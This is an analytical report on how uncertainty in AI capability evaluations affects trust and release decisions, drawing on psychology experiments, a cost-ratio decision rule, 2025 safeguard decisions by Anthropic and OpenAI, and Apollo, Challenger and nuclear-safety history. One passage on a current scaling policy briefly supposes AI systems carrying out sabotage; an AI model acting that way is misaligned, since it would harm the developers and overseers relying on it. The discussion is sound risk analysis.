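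Sometimes the first claim is a verdict without a number, as when a company describes a model's risk as very low. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, tested how reversing such a claim affected trust among 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a new vaccine was not linked to heart muscle inflammation, and later data showed that it was. According to Undark's interview with Dries, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), one version of the first statement expressed no uncertainty, another expressed uncertainty without giving a reason, a third attributed the uncertainty to the small number of people vaccinated so far, and a fourth to the difficulty of tracking patients. The authority lost less trust after the reversal if it had admitted uncertainty, and explaining the reason did not seem to do any harm.

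The evidence is mixed on whether expressing uncertainty protects forecasters from blame and lost trust. Batteux and colleagues cite one study in which people who learned of a terrorist attack blamed intelligence forecasters less if the forecasters had expressed uncertainty, and another in which investors lost more trust in financial forecasters who hadn't expressed it. They also cite a study of geological forecasts that found no difference in lost credibility after unlikely events occurred.

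*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* tested trust in an artificial adviser, which makes it relevant to automated evaluation tools. Participants trusted the adviser about equally at first, whether or not its advice included a measure of uncertainty. After the adviser failed, their trust fell significantly less if its advice had included that measure.

Readers seem to penalise, to some extent, sources that make their ranges so wide that they could never be wrong. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study in which people relied more on others' estimates, for example of the calories in food, when these were given as narrow ranges rather than as wide ranges or single numbers. Evaluators can best protect their credibility by giving a range as narrow as the evidence allows.

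Telling people in advance to expect changes may also help. Gretton and colleagues found in 2021 that reminding people of changes in COVID-19 guidance could make experts seem less credible, but the effect was smaller if people had first read that such changes are normal and show scientific progress. Evaluators could label a headline figure as a first estimate and include the date of the next one and a list of the tests that might change it. General remarks about the limits of knowledge are less promising. In a Spanish experiment on a hypothetical flu vaccine, uncertain language lowered trust in the health ministry even when the message added that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks.

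### The immediate cost of stating uncertainty

Much of the fear is about losing trust straight away, before anyone knows whether the estimate was right. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. In the first, people read a figure about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment figure was 1,484,000 people. Some readers also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

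| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly change trust in the number or the source. The verbal caveat clearly lowered trust in the number and slightly lowered trust in the source, but the effect on the source did not recur in the second experiment. A much larger study produced similar results. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, more than 10,000 people in 12 countries trusted COVID-19 statistics slightly less when they came with a range, but did not trust the source any less. Vague wording reduced trust in both the statistics and the source.

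People are often right to trust a number less after seeing its range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, the paper behind that larger study, points out that the size of the uncertainty should affect how accurate people think a figure is and how much weight they give it. An evaluator that adds "14% to 40%" to a score of 25% should want reviewers to rely less on the 25%. The evaluator has a problem only if reviewers also start to doubt its competence or honesty.

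In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around a number, and people judged the number about equally uncertain in each case. Trust in the source was highest with the narrowest range, but no lower with the widest range than with the middle one. This looks like variance neglect, though the researchers point out that people with no other context may not have known whether a range of that size was wide or narrow.

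Readers seem to respond more to warnings about the quality of the evidence than to a wider range. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* describes three experiments with 6,489 people, who reacted more strongly to signs of low-quality evidence than to signs of high-quality evidence. An evaluator who admits that poor prompts may have lowered a score should therefore expect a bigger reaction than from widening the range. The admission is still worth making if the prompts were poor, because the range doesn't include that error.

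### Does it depend on what the reader already believes?

van der Bles and colleagues found that people's existing beliefs affected how far they trusted a figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty around it. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found the opposite. In their first study, about 600 Americans rated how safe they thought the COVID-19 vaccines were. They then read either that the vaccines had a link to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that they had none. In each case, some people read a version that admitted uncertainty and gave a reason for it.

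Admitting uncertainty lowered trust among people whose beliefs fitted the evidence and raised it among people whose beliefs didn't. People who thought the vaccines were safe tended to trust a finding of "no link" less if the source hedged, but trust a finding of a link more. People who thought the vaccines were unsafe showed the reverse pattern. A second study, with 1,001 people reading about extreme weather, had the same result. The researchers attribute this to caveats making welcome evidence fit a person's beliefs less well and unwelcome evidence fit them better. They found no sign that admitting uncertainty pushed the two sides further apart in trust or belief.

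They also suggest why the 2020 experiments had different results. The earlier messages may not have been controversial enough, even on controversial topics, since people's beliefs had only small effects on trust in them. Format may matter too, because the 2025 studies expressed uncertainty only in words, which tend to affect trust more than ranges do. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and the risk to trust is probably lowest when a source gives a numerical range for an uncontroversial figure.

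People often care what an AI headline figure turns out to be. If the 2025 pattern holds for reviewers, a product team that likes the 20% figure will trust the evaluator less for hedging it, while an outside critic will trust the evaluator more. An evaluator who hears that a caveat "looked weak" should check whether the complaint came mainly from people who wanted the figure to be right.

Opposite reactions like these could also cancel out in an average. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect of stated uncertainty on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. The seven studies without major flaws also showed no overall effect. In the other 21, the comparison text already contained some uncertainty, or the two texts differed in other ways too. The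 average is good evidence that admitting uncertainty doesn't generally ruin a source's reputation, but it is weaker evidence about any particular audience, because few of the studies identified what makes some people react differently from others.

### Judging a source before the truth is known

A reviewer often has to decide how much to trust a source without knowing whether it was right. Under Bayes' theorem, a surprising report should lower trust in its source somewhat, even before anyone can check the report. Dewitt, Fenton and colleagues (2020) found in *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty* that most people don't revise their trust this way.

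They told 131 people about a taxi that had fled an accident. Ten taxis matched a partial reading of its number plate, nine of them green and one blue. A witness, who had identified the right colour in four tests out of five, said that the taxi was blue. The chance that it was blue should rise from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%

The witness's record becomes five out of six (83%) if they were right, or four out of six (67%) if they were wrong. Weighting these by their probabilities, 31% and 69%, gives an estimated accuracy of 72%, down from 80%.

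Only 21% of participants lowered their estimate of the witness's accuracy, while 56% left it unchanged and 23% raised it. Most of those who raised it said they had assumed that the witness was correct, so they used the witness's record to accept the report and then counted the report as another success. Even among the 28 people who lowered their estimate, nearly half had assumed that the taxi was green. Only eight of the 28 said they had made neither assumption, so very few people may have treated the problem as one of probabilities. When the researchers revealed that the taxi was green, about 63% of all participants lowered their estimate.

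The same mistake would distort the estimate in the invented example. With a precise headline figure, a result of 45% should lower the reviewer's trust in the second team from 80% to 28% and give a best estimate of 21.7%. A reviewer who kept that trust at 80%, as most people did with the witness, would reach 24.1%, and one who assumed the team must be right about its own competence would reach 25%.

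People who wait for certainty before revising their trust in an AI evaluator may wait a long time. Perhaps nobody will ever measure the true share of dangerous tasks that a model could have completed with better prompts, especially after a newer model has replaced it. The evaluator could then keep a good reputation it hasn't earned, or get no credit for a correct warning. Companies can reduce this problem by also asking evaluators for predictions that can be checked soon, such as the score on a larger set of tasks next month.

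Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public judging a weather service, a health authority or an official statistic. Many of the sources were fictitious, and participants usually rated them within minutes. A deployment reviewer, however, may work with the same evaluator for years, and Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on how trust changes when a source repeatedly expresses uncertainty.

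## When should a range change the decision?

A release committee should require safeguards when it expects to lose more by leaving them out than by adding them. Let p be the probability that the model is above the capability threshold, C the cost of a needless precaution and M the cost of a missed danger. Leaving the safeguards out has an expected cost of pM, and adding them has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The committee should therefore act if

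p > C / (C + M)

C covers delay, engineering work and the legitimate requests that safeguards block. M covers only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, so weak safeguards have a higher cut-off than strong ones. The committee doesn't have to express either in money, because the cut-off depends only on their ratio.

If the distribution is symmetric, a committee that acts only when its best estimate reaches the threshold is waiting until there is at least a 50% chance that the true value is that high. That would be right if a missed danger did no more harm than a needless precaution.

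### The decision in the invented example

In the invented example, the threshold is 30%. The two teams' combined best estimate is 22.4% if the headline figure's standard deviation is 4 points, and 27.3% if it is 10 points. Suppose a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless precaution. Precaution is then justified when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%.

| | Headline's standard deviation is 4 points | Headline's standard deviation is 10 points |
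|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 22.4% | 27.3% |
| Chance that the true share is 30% or more | 1.7% | 33% |
| Expected cost without safeguards | 0.34 | 6.7 |
| Expected cost with safeguards | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Better choice | Release without them | Add them |

The costs are in multiples of one needless precaution. Both best estimates are below 30%, but the right decisions are opposite.

The committee doesn't need to agree that a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless precaution. If the headline figure is imprecise, the safeguards are worthwhile as long as a missed danger is more than twice as bad, but if the figure is precise, a missed danger would have to be nearly 60 times as bad.

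The decision is much more sensitive to the headline's precision. With a ratio of 20, the decision changes when the headline's standard deviation exceeds about 4.8 points. Random variation in the choice of tasks already accounts for 4 points, so an extra error of 2.6 points from poor prompts or tools would change the decision.

The rule also treats every value above 30% as equally dangerous. If harm grows in proportion to the excess over 30%, the committee should compare the average excess, counting anything below 30% as zero. That average is 0.02 percentage points with the precise headline and 1.4 with the imprecise one. The second average is over 60 times the first, while the probabilities of exceeding 30% differ by a factor of 20. The width of the range therefore matters even more when the worst cases are much worse than those just above 30%.

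### Large revisions that change nothing

Suppose the best estimate rises from 5% to 15%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The tripling will probably get a lot of attention, but the chance that the true share is 30% or more is still about one in 10,000, so the committee should keep its existing plan.

A lower estimate can also leave the decision unchanged. If a third test lowered the 27.3% estimate to 24%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the chance that the true value is above the threshold would fall from 33% to about 7%. That chance is still above the cut-off, so the safeguards should stay.

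A small revision can matter more than either of these. If the first team finds that its standard deviation is 5 points instead of 4, the best estimate rises only from 22.4% to 23.4%, but the chance of being above the threshold rises to about 6%, so the committee should add the safeguards.

### When is more testing worth the delay?

Another test is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a needless precaution would cost $1 million, and the company could run a third, independent test with a standard deviation of 5 points.

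Given the imprecise headline figure, the committee would add the safeguards if it didn't run the test. The test has a 22% chance of bringing the probability below the cut-off, which would let the company release without them. Averaged over all possible results, the test saves about $140,000, so it isn't worth running if its price plus the cost of the delay exceeds that. Even a perfect test would be worth only about $670,000, because the worst mistake it could prevent is adding safeguards that aren't needed.

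With the precise headline figure, the same test has only a 9% chance of changing the decision. The test is still worth about $100,000, because the mistake it might prevent is 20 times as expensive.

A company can often avoid the delay by releasing the model with the safeguards and testing it afterwards. This makes sense if the safeguards are easy to remove. Releasing without them is riskier, since adding them later doesn't undo any harm that has already happened.

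### Who has to prove what?

Many organisations use a burden of proof instead of a cost ratio. One kind of rule requires action once someone has shown a danger exists, and another requires action unless someone has ruled the danger out. If both use a 95% standard of proof, the first requires action when the probability of danger is above 95%, and the second when it is above 5%. At 33%, the first rule lets the company release the model without safeguards and the second doesn't. At 1.7%, both allow the release.

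A burden of proof therefore implies how much worse one error is than the other, even if nobody has considered it. Waiting to act until danger is 95% certain is right only if a needless precaution is 19 times as bad as a missed danger. Acting unless safety is 95% certain is right if a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless precaution.

The burden of proof also affects how well companies test. If someone else must prove that a model is dangerous, a company gains by testing little, because vague evidence rarely proves anything. Poor tests cost the company money when it has to rule out the danger itself. For example, on a single test with a standard deviation of 8 points, a model would need to score below about 17% to rule out a true share of 30%. With a standard deviation of 4 points, a score of 23% would be enough.

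### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, before it had established that the model needed them. The protections included automated filters against help with biological weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As Anthropic explained at the time, the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed ordinary protections only for a model it had found to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

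Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. This evidence was suggestive, and the company concluded that it could not rule out the need for the protections. It did not reach the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4, which it judged had improved more modestly and had not come close to the threshold. Anthropic also observed that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold, so the evidence takes longest to gather when the decision most depends on it.

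Uncertain results were only part of the reason for this. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not the model needed it, partly to get practice with the safeguards. That is a good reason to take a precaution early, because a company that will soon need safeguards anyway loses little by adding them a few months ahead. C is therefore small, and the cut-off is low.

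OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent met this threshold, but it applied the safeguards for that level anyway.

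The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology questions and scored below the median expert on questions about laboratory protocols. But it correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Experts who tried the agent thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, and that its errors could delay even semi-experienced users by months. OpenAI treated all its test results as lower bounds on what the model could do, and warned that its confidence intervals could be too narrow because they covered only the variation between repeated attempts at the same questions.

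OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models had been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together cross it. This is a strong argument. If each new model improves on the last by less than the test's margin of error, a company that compares only consecutive models could cross the threshold without ever seeing a significant change.

Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who could not say for sure the model was dangerous but thought that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision, and OpenAI used almost the same wording when it applied the safeguards to GPT-5. Neither company's stated reasons include a probability or a cost ratio, so outsiders can judge whether choosing caution was sensible but not what level of risk would have led either company to decide differently.

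### How a current policy words the test

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current in December, uses different wording for different dangers:

- For models that can significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.
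- For sabotage by AI systems, the developer needs an argument as soon as it is plausible that the systems could do it. A simple argument from the systems' limited abilities may be enough at first, but the developer needs more as the risk becomes harder to rule out.
- For AI that speeds up AI research, it is enough for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported, Anthropic declared this threshold met in November on the basis of expectation.

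All three put the burden of proof on the developer, but none gives a probability. Two reviewers could agree that the chance of danger is 3% and disagree about whether the argument for safety is strong.

The burden also has less force than it did. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy recommends the "strong argument" to the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that recommendation alone. For its own models, the company plans to keep or improve the protections it introduced in 2025 and to explain why the benefits justify the remaining risks.

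*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a more exact test. A hypothetical developer sets a limit on the expected harm from misuse of its model and must argue that the harm will stay below it. The developer measures how long specialists take to get around the safeguards, and from this estimates how many real attackers would give up. It chooses assumptions more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. Changing a released model takes a month in the example, so the developer must act when the expected harm forecast for a month ahead approaches the limit.

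Using expected harm has the advantage of combining probability and severity. A committee should be careful about adding its own safety margin, though. If the developer has used a pessimistic assumption at every step, 5% may greatly overestimate the probability, and a 5% cut-off then makes the company more cautious than its cost ratio justifies.

### Does too much caution cry wolf?

A cut-off of 5% will produce many needless precautions. Even when the probability is 33%, two out of three precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. Staff and customers may then stop taking warnings seriously. In the snow-forecast experiments, students trusted forecasts less after they proved inaccurate, which gives this worry some support. Safeguards also have direct drawbacks. Anthropic accepted that its filters would inevitably block some legitimate requests, though it expected this to affect only a narrow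 range of traffic.

The loss of credibility matters, but the rule can include it. If the damage to the company's credibility from each needless precaution were as large as the direct cost, C would double and the cut-off would rise from about 5% to about 9%. That is still well below 33%, so the committee should still add safeguards.

A filter also works even if nobody believes in the danger, unlike an alarm. But people who stop believing in the danger may press the company to remove the filter or raise the cut-off. The company can make this less likely by announcing "a one in three chance" of danger instead of "a dangerous model". If the model then proves harmless, the announcement wasn't wrong, and over many such decisions people can check whether about a third of the dangers were real.

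It should also remove precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. A needless precaution does much more harm and causes much more resentment if it was described as temporary but never ends.

### Vague and conflicting probabilities

Under the rule, a 33% chance counts the same whether everyone accepts the figure or it is the average of conflicting opinions, but people often respond to the two cases differently. Psychologists call a preference for known probabilities over vague ones ambiguity aversion. They also distinguish ambiguity, which can come from a single source that gives a range, from conflict between sources.

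In three studies, Smithson (1999, *Conflict aversion*) found that people generally preferred two sources that agreed on a vague message to two that gave precise but conflicting messages, even when both pairs conveyed the same information. Participants also thought the conflicting sources were less credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspect that a source is untrustworthy, and that it makes them uncomfortable because they have to disagree with somebody.

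The preference was clear when the possible outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad, and they preferred conflict when a bad outcome was likely. The disagreeing sources lost credibility in every case. A release committee considering a possible danger might therefore not mind a disagreement between two teams much, but still think less of both teams.

The way a company presents the estimates may also matter. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants treated conflict and ambiguity alike when each was compared with a guaranteed payment, but strongly avoided conflict when they had to choose directly between the two. Baillon and colleagues (2012) found that people give extra weight to sources that express certainty. This is a problem when the second team reports a range of 16% to 48% and the first team looks more certain only because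 it left out the range around its headline figure of 20%.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked US actuaries and underwriters what they would charge to insure 1,000 homes, each of which could suffer $100,000 of damage from flood, hurricane or fire. Two firms advised on the probability of damage. Sometimes both estimated 1%, sometimes both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and sometimes one estimated 0.5% and the other 2%.

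For a one-year contract, the insurers charged 25% to 30% more on average when the probability was uncertain. Much of this increase may come from arithmetic rather than ambiguity aversion. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who used the midpoint would charge 25% more than at 1%, even with no dislike of uncertainty. Smithson (2015) points out in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* that the best single figure for a range depends on how someone constructed the range. If the firms meant "1%, give or take a factor of two", the best figure may be closer to 1%, and more of the increase would be due to aversion.

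Disagreement between the two firms also changed premiums, even though their figures had the same midpoint as the agreed range. Compared with that range, the conflicting figures raised premiums by 8.5% for floods and 13.9% for hurricanes but lowered them by 8.3% for fires.

None of these effects would matter much in the invented example. A committee that raised its probabilities by 30% would go from 1.7% to 2.2%, or from 33% to 43%, and would make the same decision.

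### Do numbers make officials reckless?

Intelligence agencies have often preferred words like "likely" to percentages, partly because they feared that numbers would make shaky judgements look scientific and encourage officials to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this concern on 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers, and on members of the public. Participants read about proposals such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some read, for example, that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others that the chance was 65%. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

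The numbers did not make officials more willing to act. Among 199 officials who read only about the hostage rescue, average support for it was 5.33 when the odds were given in words and 4.52 when they were given in numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. But the other 208 officials read about three proposals, each with favourable, neutral or unfavourable odds, and numbers lowered their support by only 0.10 overall, which could easily be chance. Only the neutral version of the hostage rescue showed a significant drop. The study is therefore good evidence that numbers don't make officials reckless, but much weaker evidence that numbers generally make them cautious.

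In every scenario, the proposed action was also the risky one. For an AI company, the risky action is usually the release, so numbers might make a committee more willing to wait. But if numbers make people reluctant to act in general, they would make a committee less willing to add safeguards. Friedman and colleagues also point out that acting on incomplete information is sometimes the best choice.

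Producing numbers was harder than reading them. Using percentages made participants more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, especially those who were least accurate. Training seems able to fix this. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a later study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

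### When is the aversion defensible?

Insurers have a good reason to charge more for vague probabilities. If the true chance of damage is 2% instead of 1%, expected claims on the 1,000 homes are $2 million instead of $1 million, and the insurer has underpriced every policy. Selling more policies doesn't average out that error, and a large enough error could bankrupt the company. An AI company that releases one model to millions of people is in a similar position, because a mistake about the model's abilities affects every user at once.

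Ambiguity aversion also makes sense if the missing information will arrive soon and waiting has few drawbacks, or if somebody with an interest in the decision may be withholding it. Friedman and colleagues mention an ethical argument as well. Jurors shouldn't convict a probably guilty defendant without reliable evidence, and officials might reasonably demand the same before using force. Applied to AI, that argument supports demanding good evidence before exposing other people to a possible danger, but gives much less reason to demand it before installing a filter.

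It is reasonable to distrust conflicting sources when their stated errors can't explain the gap, as when two precise estimates put the share at 20% and 44%. Estimates of 20% and 32% give no reason for suspicion if their standard deviations are 10 and 8 points. The 33% figure already includes that uncertainty, so a committee that adds a further margin just because the teams disagree counts it twice.

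## How did officials treat such conflicts in spaceflight, nuclear power, intelligence and flood forecasting?

Officials at NASA, the US nuclear regulator, the White House and in towns along the Red River had far more at stake than most participants in experiments, who lose little if they misjudge a range. Good records survive of what these officials knew and did, but each case happened only once, so nobody can say how a different response would have turned out.

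### Apollo

In the 1960s NASA publicly promised to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home safely. But a probabilistic risk analysis, which calculates a system's chance of failure from the chances that its parts will fail, put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", according to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021), a paper by a NASA engineer. NASA's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended numerical risk assessment. The head of Apollo reliability and safety decided that "statistics don't count for anything".

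Apollo crews then attempted seven landings and made six, and every crew came home. If each mission had had a 5% chance of success, the chance of six or more successes in seven attempts would have been about one in ten million. So the estimate was badly wrong about the missions NASA actually flew.

NASA had some reason to suspect this at the time. The methods were new, and analysts tended to allow for uncertainty by using cautious failure rates instead of average ones. If a mission needs 50 things to go right and each has a 1% chance of failing, the mission has a 61% chance of success. If an analyst cautiously puts each failure rate at 6%, the estimate falls to under 5%.

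The estimate may also have been closer to the truth for the spacecraft as it was when analysts made it, since a warning can look wrong later if it prompts people to fix the problem. Jones credits Apollo's success largely to an early awareness of the danger, which led to cautious mission plans and careful design. After three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad in 1967, NASA cut back on combustible materials and gave working engineers more power to challenge a design.

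NASA was therefore entitled to doubt the figure and continue the programme. But its reason for ending the analysis was bad, because the harm a number might do to public support has no bearing on its accuracy. NASA could have kept the figure private, asked the analysts to use average failure rates with ranges around them, and found out which parts contributed most to the risk. An AI company that cancels an alarming evaluation because the result might leak makes the same mistake, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

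Apollo's success hid the mistake. Jones suggested in an earlier paper, *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019), that the success left NASA overconfident and careless.

### The Space Shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

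Better evidence was already available from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it just below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster meant about a 1 in 50 chance of a booster failure on each flight.

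NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had carried no people. Engineers do take more care over crewed rockets, but that can't plausibly justify a failure rate a thousand times lower. NASA argued in a February 1985 document that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

NASA had also seen a conflicting estimate and overridden it. The agency needed a risk analysis because the shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. According to Jones, the first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that this had "no quantitative justification at all". The episode counts against Jones's main claim, that the end of risk analysis under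 Apollo caused the Challenger disaster, because NASA did get a realistic number for the shuttle but replaced it with a more convenient one.

Managers drew comfort from the 24 flights that had come back safely. But if the risk had been 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, there would still have been a 79% chance of 24 safe flights. That record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure. Even someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure before the first flight should have been 89% sure of the engineers' figure after the loss.

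On some of those safe flights, hot gas had also eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, as deep as a third of their radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three. NASA also used a curve to predict the erosion, but the measurements behind it ranged from half to twice the curve's values. So when the curve predicted erosion of a third of the radius, two thirds was quite possible, even if everything else in the model was right.

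Engineers disagreed with one another, as well as with managers, about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance, and NASA's own engineers at its Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, and NASA management again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman made his own estimate from the test record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting known problems that NASA hadn't solved.

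A manager faced with estimates from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10,000 could reasonably have been unsure which was right. But none of those estimates supported 1 in 100,000, so the managers' confidence was not justified by what they knew before the accident.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones describes, concluded that most of the managers had acted in good faith and followed the rules. NASA had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal, and its launch process required quantitative data to stop a flight, so engineers' concerns were not enough. On the eve of the launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but could not prove that it made the launch unsafe. NASA had put the burden of proof on those who saw a danger, although missing a real danger would do far more harm than delaying a launch unnecessarily.

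Two of the 135 shuttle flights ended in the loss of the orbiter, a rate of about 1 in 68. The 95% confidence interval, from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 19, includes the engineers' figure and excludes the managers' by a wide margin. But *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a retrospective NASA analysis, found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and fell mainly after accidents had shown what needed fixing. By the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start. If the final risk was around 1 in 100, the early risk was nearer 1 in 10, and the engineers had been too optimistic as well.

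### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, a very large analysis of the risks of nuclear power plants. Its headline verdict was that these risks were "very low" compared with others. The commission said in its press release that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

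Members of Congress had misgivings, especially about the executive summary, and in 1977 the commission asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In September 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed that their error bounds were "greatly understated". Data were often scarce, some statistical methods were questionable, and the analysts had been unable to quantify common-cause failures, in which a single event such as a fire disables several safety systems at once.

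For very small probabilities, a wider range usually matters even if the central estimate stays the same, because the long upper tail raises the mean. Suppose a study's 90% range for the yearly chance of an accident runs from a fifth of the median to five times the median. If the distribution is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the range should really run from a twentieth of the median to 20 times the median, the mean is 5.3 times the median, and the expected number of accidents more than triples.

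In January 1979 the commission accepted the group's findings. In a policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. But the Lewis group had also praised the study's methods as the best available, and the commission went on supporting them. It gave its staff detailed instructions:

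- They could use the methods to compare designs or to rank possible accidents by importance.
- They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision.
- They had to send the Lewis report and the policy statement with every copy of the study.
- They had to check which past decisions had relied on the study's figures, so that the commission could decide whether that reliance was justified.

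This is the best response in these cases. A method can rank risks well even if it can't measure them in absolute terms, because an error that affects every estimate in the same way cancels out in a comparison. NASA, by contrast, kept its reassuring message about Apollo and threw out the method.

The commission could have acted sooner. Critics had been commenting on the draft since April 1974, and the Lewis group found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some of their good points. The withdrawal also hurt the commission publicly. The following week, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* described it as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy, although the Lewis group had never said that reactors were more dangerous than the study claimed.

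Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission had based its decision on flaws in the study, so the decision would have been just as sound without the accident that makes it look far-sighted.

### The bin Laden raid

In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, collected accounts of the estimates Obama heard. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95%. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. Most of those present seemed to favour about 80%, and a few went as low as 40% or 30%.

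Obama complained that these were "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50. A week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" in a television interview that the radio station WUSF (2014) replayed.

Friedman and Zeckhauser, two of the researchers behind the later experiments on national security officials, argue that the president could have got a clearer answer. In their example, 40% of the marbles in one urn are red, and 80% in another. Someone who doesn't know which urn they are drawing from has a 60% chance of getting a red marble. Anyone who calls it 50% is giving more weight to the first urn without a reason. In the same way, conflicting probabilities always imply a single probability, their average weighted by how credible each one is.

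Weighted equally, estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%. The 40% estimate came from a "Red Team" whose job was to question the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser think it deserved less weight. Excluding it raises the average to 78%. The team leader's 95% might deserve less weight too, since some colleagues suspected him of seeing what he hoped to see.

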